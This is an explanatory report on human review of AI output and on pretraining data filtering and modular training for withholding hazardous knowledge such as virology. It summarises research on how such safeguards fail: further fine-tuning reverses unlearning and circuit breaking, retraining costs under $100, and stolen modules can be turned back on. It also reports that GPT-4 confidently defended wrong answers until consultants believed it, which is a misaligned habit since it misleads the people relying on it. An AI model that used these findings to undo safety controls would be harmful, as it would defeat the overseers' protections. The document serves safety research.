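A person can improve on an AI only where the AI is wrong and the person is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the model that set the capability record in August 2025. More than 420 online participants answered questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long texts and detection of deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9 percent right, while the majority answer of several people was right 49.9 percent of the time. People did better than GPT-5-mini on only one of eight datasets, a test of detecting deception, and by less than two percentage points.

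The AI, GPT-5-mini, was wrong and the people right on just 8.9 percent of questions. Always choosing correctly between their answers would therefore have added nearly nine points to the AI's score. The best method that Xu and colleagues tried, which chose between the answers according to how confident the AI and the people were, added only 0.4 points, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

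They also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about, by showing them its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 percent. But they improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were not specialists, and experts might catch more of the AI's mistakes.

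Experts do not always do better with AI, however. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

How people and AI share the work can change such results. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) summarises another study of doctors, in which ChatGPT and a doctor together did better than either alone when ChatGPT diagnosed first and the doctor gave a second opinion. When the order was reversed, they did worse than ChatGPT alone. Another approach is to combine separate diagnoses, so that nobody has to decide when to trust the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make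 the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups with several people and several AI models did best on written cases, because people and AI made different errors. That advantage would shrink if the AI's errors became rare, or if people began to make the same ones.

### Who keeps control of the work

People also differ in how much of a job they hand over. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) watched 244 consultants use GPT-4 to work through a business problem and recommend to a chief executive which brand to back. Nobody told them how to work with it. About 60 percent were "cyborgs", who talked with the AI at every step, challenged it and asked it to check its results. Another 14 percent were "centaurs", who ran the analysis themselves and used the AI for chosen parts. The remaining 27 percent were "self-automators", who gave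 it the whole job and accepted its output with few changes.

Centaurs picked the right brand most often. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos, but when they asked GPT-4 to check a wrong answer, it sometimes defended the answer so confidently that they believed it. By most standards the cyborgs were the expert users, since they broke the task into parts, pushed back and asked for verification. But this skill didn't give them control, because they relied on GPT-4 to check its own answers, while the centaurs could compare those answers with their own analysis.

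The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. According to Candelon and colleagues, centaurs also deepened their knowledge of the business, cyborgs learned to handle AI, and self-automators did neither. Because the styles were self-chosen, the study can't show that they caused these differences in expertise either.

### Losing the skill needed to check

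Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that reliance on AI can weaken people's own ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 participants in all. In two of them, people solved fraction problems, and some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the solutions. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

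In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57 percent of the last problems, compared with 74 percent for people who never had it. They also skipped more problems. But the comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group whose AI could answer for them. In the second experiment, they instead tested everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer clear.

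Most of the remaining loss was among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Again, people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so Liu and colleagues can't say whether the effect fades or builds up over months. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse after it was gone, and people asked more often when asking cost them less.

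In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied work where the skill people lose is the one they need to supervise AI. They had 52 software engineers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Engineers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, reports that the gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent.

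These experiments mostly show people failing to acquire or practise a skill. It is harder to establish whether experts lose skills they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who had used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4 percent of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. That finding is contested, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the patients or the clinics. If the drop is real, it happened to doctors who had learned the job without AI.

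### When a person's corrections make results worse

The earlier arithmetic of review also limits how many right answers a reviewer can spoil before the review does more harm than good. If an AI is right with probability p and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils must stay below c × (1 − p) / p. For a reviewer who corrects half of the errors, the limit is about 5.6 percent if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and about 0.5 percent if it is right 99 percent of the time. In a batch of 1,000 answers with ten errors, that reviewer would fix five, so the review improves the batch only if the reviewer spoils no more than four of the 990 right answers.

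Riedl and Weidmann's figures from the experiment with one-way advice imply that participants were right on about 70 percent of the book reviews that the AI misjudged, and wrong on about 5 percent of those it judged correctly. For beer reviews the rates were roughly 73 and 8 percent, and for LSAT questions 44 and 17 percent. If those rates stayed the same as the AI improved, human review would begin to lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 94 percent of the time on book reviews, 90 percent on beer reviews and 72 percent on LSAT questions.

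The rates would probably change with a better AI. People might learn to defer to it, which would lower f. But they would then probably let more errors through, and the errors a strong model still makes may be harder to see. If people also lose practice because the AI does the work, c would fall further. Training might have the opposite effect, as the results on feedback suggest.

Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that skill in using AI could well become more valuable as models improve. But having a person read each answer and decide whether to accept it becomes a less effective form of control, and on ordinary errors it can do harm. People keep more control where they have an independent way to check a result, or where they review only the few decisions in which one missed error would do serious harm. They can also decide in advance what the system will be unable to do. Such a limit doesn't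 depend on the user noticing anything, but someone has to build it into the model or the system around it.

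## Filtering training data so that a model never learns a skill

Developers can limit what a model learns before training begins by removing texts that teach an unwanted skill. Experiments suggest that this works better than trying to remove the skill afterwards, and that the effect grows with model size, at least among small models. But filtering only slows a model's progress in a subject, and it does not block information that the model receives later.

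### Why a learned skill is so hard to remove

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier research that removing an ability from a base model (the model that pretraining produces) is extremely hard. Unlearning methods try to do this with a little further training, but models don't store each subject in a separate place that developers could cut out, and the change tends to be shallow.

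In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. They applied it to a model that knew about biological threats, and the model then did badly on questions about them. But the safeguard quickly stopped working after some ordinary further training on harmless text. Companies routinely adapt models this way, so a customer could undo such a safeguard without knowing it was there.

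### Filtering step by step

Filtering takes five steps:

1. Developers define the knowledge to keep out and the neighbouring knowledge to keep in.
2. They train a classifier, a program that scores each text by how likely it is to belong to the unwanted subject.
3. They choose a cut-off score.
4. They remove everything that scores above it, either as whole documents or as single words.
5. They train a model from scratch on the rest. Researchers also train a twin on the unfiltered data, to measure what the filter changed.

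Small research models can't do anything very dangerous, so researchers test filtering on substitutes for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are somewhat relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Rathi and Radford tried to keep models ignorant of medicine without reducing their knowledge of biology, which is close enough to medicine to show whether a filter removes too much.

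A good classifier is hard to build. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways for Anthropic to detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate in early tests had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each document, but this cost too much for a whole training collection, so they used a much smaller model. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. They suspect that their test documents, which an AI had written, differed too much from real training data. A developer may therefore learn that a filter is poor only after paying for a training run.

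### What slips through

Two numbers describe a filter's errors:

precision = harmful documents removed / all documents removed

recall = harmful documents removed / all harmful documents

Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter removes 2,000 documents, of which 900 are harmful. Its precision is 45 percent and its recall is 90 percent. The 1,100 harmless documents it removed are only about 0.1 percent of the collection, but the 100 harmful ones it missed may be a bigger problem, because they could repeat much of what the other 900 contained.

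Models can learn a surprising amount from the data that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French even though its English training documents contained only occasional scraps of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied filtering for quality rather than safety, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data.

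Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured what happens when a filter has low recall, meaning that it misses much of the text it should remove. They trained models of 800 million parameters (adjustable weights) and tried to keep them from learning virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In one experiment they labelled only half of the training data, so the filter let through any unwanted text in the other half. This filtering weakened the model only slightly in the withheld subjects, where it still predicted text as well as an unfiltered model 85 percent of the way through training.

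Developers can raise recall by lowering the cut-off, but this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried cut-offs that removed between 3 and 50 percent of the training text. They found that a larger model could partly make up for an aggressive filter by learning the wanted subjects from the text that remained. The most aggressive filters still made models worse at everything.

### Removing whole documents

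O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter began with a list of terms that an AI model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the nonprofit lab that led the project, reports that the list had about 6,000 terms and that the filter screened more than 400 million documents.

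The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two listed terms, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A gentler version passed flagged documents to a classifier during a short final stage and restored those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The researchers first had to fix the test, WMDP-Bio, because a model could do fairly well on it without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so that it could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered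 model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered the score further. The filtered models showed no clear loss in unrelated subjects.

Filtering did best against deliberate tampering, which is the main danger for open-weight models. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant science, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. That much training still takes little computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

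O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They expect getting the data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Their argument is weaker when the missing data is public, as most protein sequences are.

O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he has since become more pessimistic. He thinks filtering alone won't protect open-weight models as they become more capable, and that he could have made the risks clearer.

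### Removing single words

Filtering whole documents means either losing useful text or keeping unwanted paragraphs. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They marked the medical passages in a sample of documents using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can describe in words. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over all the training data.

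Researchers tested two ways of filtering medical words from training data. In loss masking, the model reads the words but training does not reward it for predicting them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering individual tokens harmed the model's ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

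A change in prediction error is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford expressed the lost ability in training compute:

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

A slowdown of 10 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents produced a slowdown of about 30, and removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000.

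The second figure is probably less exact than it looks, because it appears to depend on extending the trend line beyond the data. The study's models span a roughly 100-fold range of compute, so an unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any of them.

Other tests confirm that the effect was large. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, without a noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

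Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that doesn't understand a subject is harder to control when the subject comes up. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused health questions and other requests almost equally often. Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it could refuse a whole missing subject but would struggle to treat two missing subjects differently.

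### What happens as models grow

The slowdown increased with model size for both documents and tokens. A little algebra shows what this implies. Suppose the loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^−a for unfiltered models, where C is training compute, and in proportion to C^−b for filtered ones. Rathi and Radford found that b is smaller than a, meaning that filtered models gain less medical ability from extra compute. Setting the two losses equal gives:

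slowdown is proportional to C^(1 − b/a)

If b were half of a, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model would still improve, matching an unfiltered model with ten times the compute of the one it matched before. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can therefore widen while the filtered model keeps getting better at the forbidden subject. If danger begins at a fixed level of ability, filtering postpones when models reach it, possibly by a long time.

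Roland and colleagues also found a widening gap in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from harmless text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from facts specific to the subject, which the filter removes.

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside language. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences and withheld viral proteins from some of them. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored by how well their rankings matched laboratory measurements, with 1 as a perfect match. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071. The filtered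 models' gain was about 36 percent of the unfiltered models' gain on viral proteins, and 99 percent on other proteins.

The results behind these averages vary a lot. Retroviruses accounted for roughly three quarters of the largest filtered model's drop in ability to predict viral sequences, mainly because a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models had learned that family best. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

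It is less clear whether larger filtered models are also harder to tamper with. In the protein study, restoring the lost ability cost more in larger models, but still under $80 for the largest. The extra training needed, as a share of pretraining, also grew with size. Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank as their language models got larger, but it shrank faster for a leading unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model recovered with one-thirteenth as much training as the model trained with tokens removed.

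The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also consider it an open question whether models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering.

Rathi and Radford used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 to help label data for far weaker models. But a company training the strongest model in the world has no stronger one to help with the labelling.

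### What a filter cannot keep out

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned during training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and, with each question, gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination of defences held up when models were both trained further and given the abstracts.

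An agent with a search tool can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search directly, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for looking up a single fact, but less convincing for a strong agent, which could find dozens of papers, compare them and explain to a novice how they fit together.

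Filtering is also limited because some knowledge has both harmful and ordinary uses. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filters mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. A more careful cut-off avoided any significant loss in useful subjects, but accuracy on harmful questions fell only from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Because guessing alone would score 25 percent, they describe this as a 33 percent reduction in accuracy above chance, which means two thirds of it remained. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be impossible to separate some harmful abilities cleanly from useful ones, whether by filtering or by building models with removable parts.

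Some abilities also arise from data that no filter would catch. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models still produced some unsafe pictures after a filter had removed every picture it labelled unsafe from their training data, even when the researchers used stricter definitions of "safe". When they replaced synthetic training images with real ones, the unsafe share rose to 23.1 percent. An image model can presumably combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. The exact details of a laboratory procedure should be harder to reconstruct, but Casper and colleagues note that language models can sometimes infer facts that their training data only implies.

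Evidence from protein models is mixed on whether filtering keeps a skill out. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some viral families from training, the models did worse mostly on those families and did not make up for the gap by learning from the others. But later training on non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed, restored part of the missing ability to predict viral mutations.

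### Whole sciences, narrow topics and manners

Filtering seems to work best when the unwanted knowledge forms a broad field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering limits harmful capabilities more effectively across broad domains than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues similarly find that it works well for entire scientific or engineering domains but poorly for niche scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxic language.

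O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering removes knowledge more easily than rudeness. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so removing those documents can remove the fact. Rudeness requires no special information, and a model can produce it from words learned in harmless text. Seeing bad behaviour in training may also help a model recognise and avoid it, which fits the finding that models trained on less toxic text sometimes resist manipulation less well. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because no one has varied the type of content while keeping everything else the same.

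Narrow filters can work. In the protein study, a filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of the data, worsened the model's predictions of viral sequences nearly two thirds as much as one that removed 4.8 percent. But biologists had already sorted those proteins by the virus they came from. No one has sorted the web's dangerous paragraphs this way, so a narrow filter for text must rely on a classifier to find them.

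### Who filters now, and what remains untested

Most leading developers do some filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues report that a later study found this filtering ineffective. They can't say why, because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much they spent removing it. Makers of biological models also filter, and the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

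Filtering can also be much less ambitious. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's training text, and leaves harm-specific detection for future work.

Outsiders have no good way to check such statements, because they don't see the data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

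Even a developer that wants to test its filter would find it expensive. The experiments above could measure the effect of filtering because researchers also trained a matching model on unfiltered data. Doing this for a frontier model would mean paying for a second huge training run and creating the model the filter was meant to prevent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls experiments on pretraining data potentially powerful but expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

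Nobody has published such a comparison at frontier scale. The scaling studies stop at 5 billion parameters, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion, about 4% as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. None of these studies gave filtered language models the long reinforcement learning that gives current models much of their skill, or let them work for days with a browser and a large collection of scientific papers.

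## One model with parts that can be switched off

Filtering withholds a skill from everyone, including people who need it for legitimate work. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs a model with advanced virology, while other users get one without it. A developer who relies on filtering has to train a separate model for each combination of subjects, which is too expensive for frontier models. Vetting customers doesn't solve this by itself. Roland and colleagues point out that companies currently grant access to whole models, so a customer gets either every ability or a model that is weaker in general.

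Modular training is an attempt to produce several models from one training run. The developer stores knowledge of a subject in a known set of weights, then deletes those weights for most users and keeps them for a few. Ordinary training spreads knowledge throughout the network, so the developer has to control where that knowledge is stored during training.

### Directing a subject into reserved weights

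*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, or SGTM. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and hidden units, which process the result. The largest model in the study had 254 million parameters in 16 layers, with 32 heads and 4,096 hidden units per layer. The researchers reserved one head and 64 hidden units in every layer for biology.

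For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the prediction error. SGTM multiplies the gradient by a mask of 1 or 0. In simplified form:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

A mask of 0 leaves the weight as it was. What happens to each weight depends on the label of the text:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
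|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The step in the second row prepares the model for the deletion. The reserved weights are set to zero whenever the model reads text with any other label, so the general weights learn to work without them. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero permanently.

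Unlabelled text trains the whole model, so a biology article that the classifier missed could teach biology to the general weights. In practice, most of that learning seems to end up in the reserved weights, because once they have begun to specialise in a subject, further text on it changes them most, with or without a label. Shilov and colleagues call this self-reinforcing localisation and confirmed it by measuring the size of the updates with all masks turned off.

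### Tests with Spanish and with biology

The researchers first trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide as many labels as they liked. To measure how much Spanish reached the general weights, they defined:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

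When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. This percentage is called leakage. For filtering, it is 100 percent by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM also removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did at most combinations of missed and wrongly flagged stories, though the model usually learned English a little less well.

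Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are tiny. Spanish is also probably easier to isolate than a scientific field, because many Spanish words never appear in English stories.

The 254-million-parameter model was a harder test. Shilov and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia and took the labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labels included any mistakes the classifier made. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the share of the unfiltered model's training compute needed to match each result.

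| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after deletion | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5 percent less compute. The filtered models score above 100 percent on general knowledge because they trained on other articles in the time saved on biology.

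All of these figures come from prediction loss. Models this small do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge even when none has been removed, so the researchers had to use loss as a stand-in for ability. Loss can exaggerate a deletion's effect. For example, a damaged model might give a few common biology words a probability of one in 10,000, and each would add 9.2 to the summed loss, even if the model retained most of its knowledge of the subject. Shilov and colleagues therefore let every model readjust the overall probability of each token before they measured loss. They also checked individual tokens and found that loss had risen across biology vocabulary generally. These checks make a superficial effect unlikely, but they don't measure how the model would do on a real task.

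Retraining gave similar evidence. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed retraining on 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

The weakness was that the complete model, before any deletion, was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute. That would have made it a poor tool for a biosecurity laboratory. Letting more of the weights learn from biology raised the figure to 70 percent, but it also left the version for everyone else at 12 percent after the deletion, higher than with either filter.

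### Four switches in one model

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, to serve both kinds of user. It adds small modules to each layer beside a large core. Their main experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The output of a layer's hidden units is then:

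output = core + m₁ × virology + m₂ × cybersecurity + m₃ × nuclear physics + m₄ × Lisp

Each m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off, which gives 16 possible configurations.

The 800-million-parameter version was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text (the core data) and about 40 million tokens on each restricted subject (the auxiliary data). On a virology paper, the core and the virology module predicted the text together. The module was always updated, but the core was updated only about half the time. On general text, the core was always updated, and a randomly chosen module was switched on one time in five. This trained the core to work with or without the modules.

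Roland and colleagues score each configuration by its compute ratio, as in the Wikipedia table but written as a decimal. A configuration that scores 0.5 matches the unfiltered model halfway through training. They compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, one trained without any of the restricted subjects and four trained with one each. They also tested LoRA, which trains a small add-on for each subject on top of a filtered model, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

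| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed subjects almost as well as filtering, using a fifth of the training compute. Its higher score on the subjects it kept may be partly because its training sampled the restricted text three or four times as often as that text's share of the data. MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge, which returned after retraining on only about half a million tokens per subject. An attacker with more data would recover more from any of these models.

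The simpler LoRA add-ons did about as well as GRAM in this comparison, and this remained true as the models grew. Across seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on removed subjects fell from 0.70 to 0.42, close to filtering at every size. On general text it scored 0.96 at the largest size, a loss of general ability equivalent to about 4 percent of training. The two largest sizes had only one run each. As with filtering, the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

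### Three users of the same model

Suppose a company offers the 800-million-parameter model to three kinds of user. Members of the public get the core alone, with the switches at (0, 0, 0, 0). A vetted biosecurity laboratory also gets the virology part, with the switches at (1, 0, 0, 0). The company's safety testers, who need to find the worst the model can do, get all four parts, with the switches at (1, 1, 1, 1). The server looks up each user's account, sets the switches and runs the same core for everyone.

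Roland and colleagues measured the configurations that the laboratory and the testers would use:

| User | General text | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity laboratory | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Safety testers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The public would probably get about the same scores as the laboratory in the last three subjects. In an earlier experiment with story topics, switching on one module barely changed the scores for the others.

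The Lisp switch works very well, but the cybersecurity switch has much less effect. With the cybersecurity module off, the laboratory's model still predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the unfiltered model did three quarters of the way through training. Most of what a model needs to predict these papers seems to come from ordinary text and code, so the module is probably not the problem. The LoRA version scored 0.72 in the same configuration, although its core had never been trained on cybersecurity papers.

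The testers' model loses some general ability, falling from 0.96 to 0.90, because it was not trained with all four modules on. LoRA dropped much further, from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text and from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology. This difference is the best reason to prefer GRAM if a company wants to sell many different combinations.

### Missing and mistaken labels

GRAM also did better than filtering in the experiment with half the labels missing. Filtering had barely worked there, scoring 0.85 on the restricted subjects, while GRAM scored 0.60 with its modules deleted. Retraining the models to recover the knowledge raised GRAM's score to 0.76 and left filtering's at 0.85, which removed much of GRAM's advantage.

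The missing half of the labels was also chosen at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual cases, such as a dangerous procedure in the middle of a chemistry lecture, and these may differ too much from the labelled examples for the right module to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as a question for further research. The Wikipedia test of SGTM is better evidence on this point because it used a real classifier, though it covers a much smaller model and a harmless subject.

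### Adding removable parts to a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both require developers to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method intended to move knowledge around in existing models. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

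REX finds the eight experts in each layer that the model uses much more for dangerous text than for general text, and copies them. Further training on dangerous text changes only the copies, and training on general text changes only the originals. The router learns to send dangerous text to the copies and general text to the originals. The developer then deletes the copies and uses RMU to remove any dangerous knowledge that remains.

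Because these models are larger, Jin and colleagues could test them with multiple-choice questions instead of measuring loss. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 initially answered 83 percent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. After the whole procedure, it scored 81 percent with the extra experts attached and 32 percent without them. Guessing would score 25 percent.

Deleting the experts accounts for only part of this. Without the RMU step the reduced model still scored 63 percent, so the low figure depends heavily on RMU, which other researchers have found easy to reverse. Jin and colleagues report that the public version reached only 43 percent after further training on harmless text, while a model treated with RMU alone went back up to 78 percent. But they kept the extra experts attached during that training and deleted them afterwards. When they trained the reduced model by itself, it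 rose to 63 percent. Anyone who downloads the public version would also have to train it without the experts, because the developer keeps them. REX therefore protects a model better during the developer's own later training than after release.

### Skills that share the same weights

The same experiments show how much a subject overlaps with related ones. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but they accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the marks that the three models lost when REX removed knowledge of biological threats. One model scored 68 percent on those subjects after REX, compared with 86 percent after RMU alone. A public version like this would be less useful to nurses and biology students.

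Practical skills may be harder to separate than facts. A model that learns to find mistakes in ordinary programs learns much of what an attacker needs, from training data that would not be labeled as cybersecurity. Current models acquire many such skills through reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. The further training in the REX study used example answers, not reinforcement learning.

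As with filtering, users can supply the knowledge that the public version lacks. A reader commenting on a forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that someone would have to feed the model a great deal of virology, which takes computation and gives the developer of a closed model a chance to notice. This is a fair answer for a model that runs on a company's servers, but the developer can't see what people do with a model they download and run on their own machines.

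### Combining parts and stealing them

GRAM has handled 20 modules in a small model trained on stories, and general performance held steady as the number grew. Four modules make 16 configurations, but 20 make more than a million, and no developer could test them all for danger. Two modules that are acceptable separately might be dangerous together, perhaps knowledge of a pathogen and knowledge of automated laboratory equipment. The composability experiment measured how well the model predicted text in each subject. It did not test whether several modules together made a harmful task possible, which would matter more to a company deciding what to sell. People with different permissions could also pool their answers, and switching modules off cannot prevent that.

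Theft is a greater danger here than with filtering. A thief who copies the complete model can turn on every module, including the one for virology. If the developer had instead filtered virology out of all its training data, there would be no virology model to steal. The developer could reduce this risk by storing the modules separately from the core, with stricter security, and by loading them only on machines that serve vetted users.

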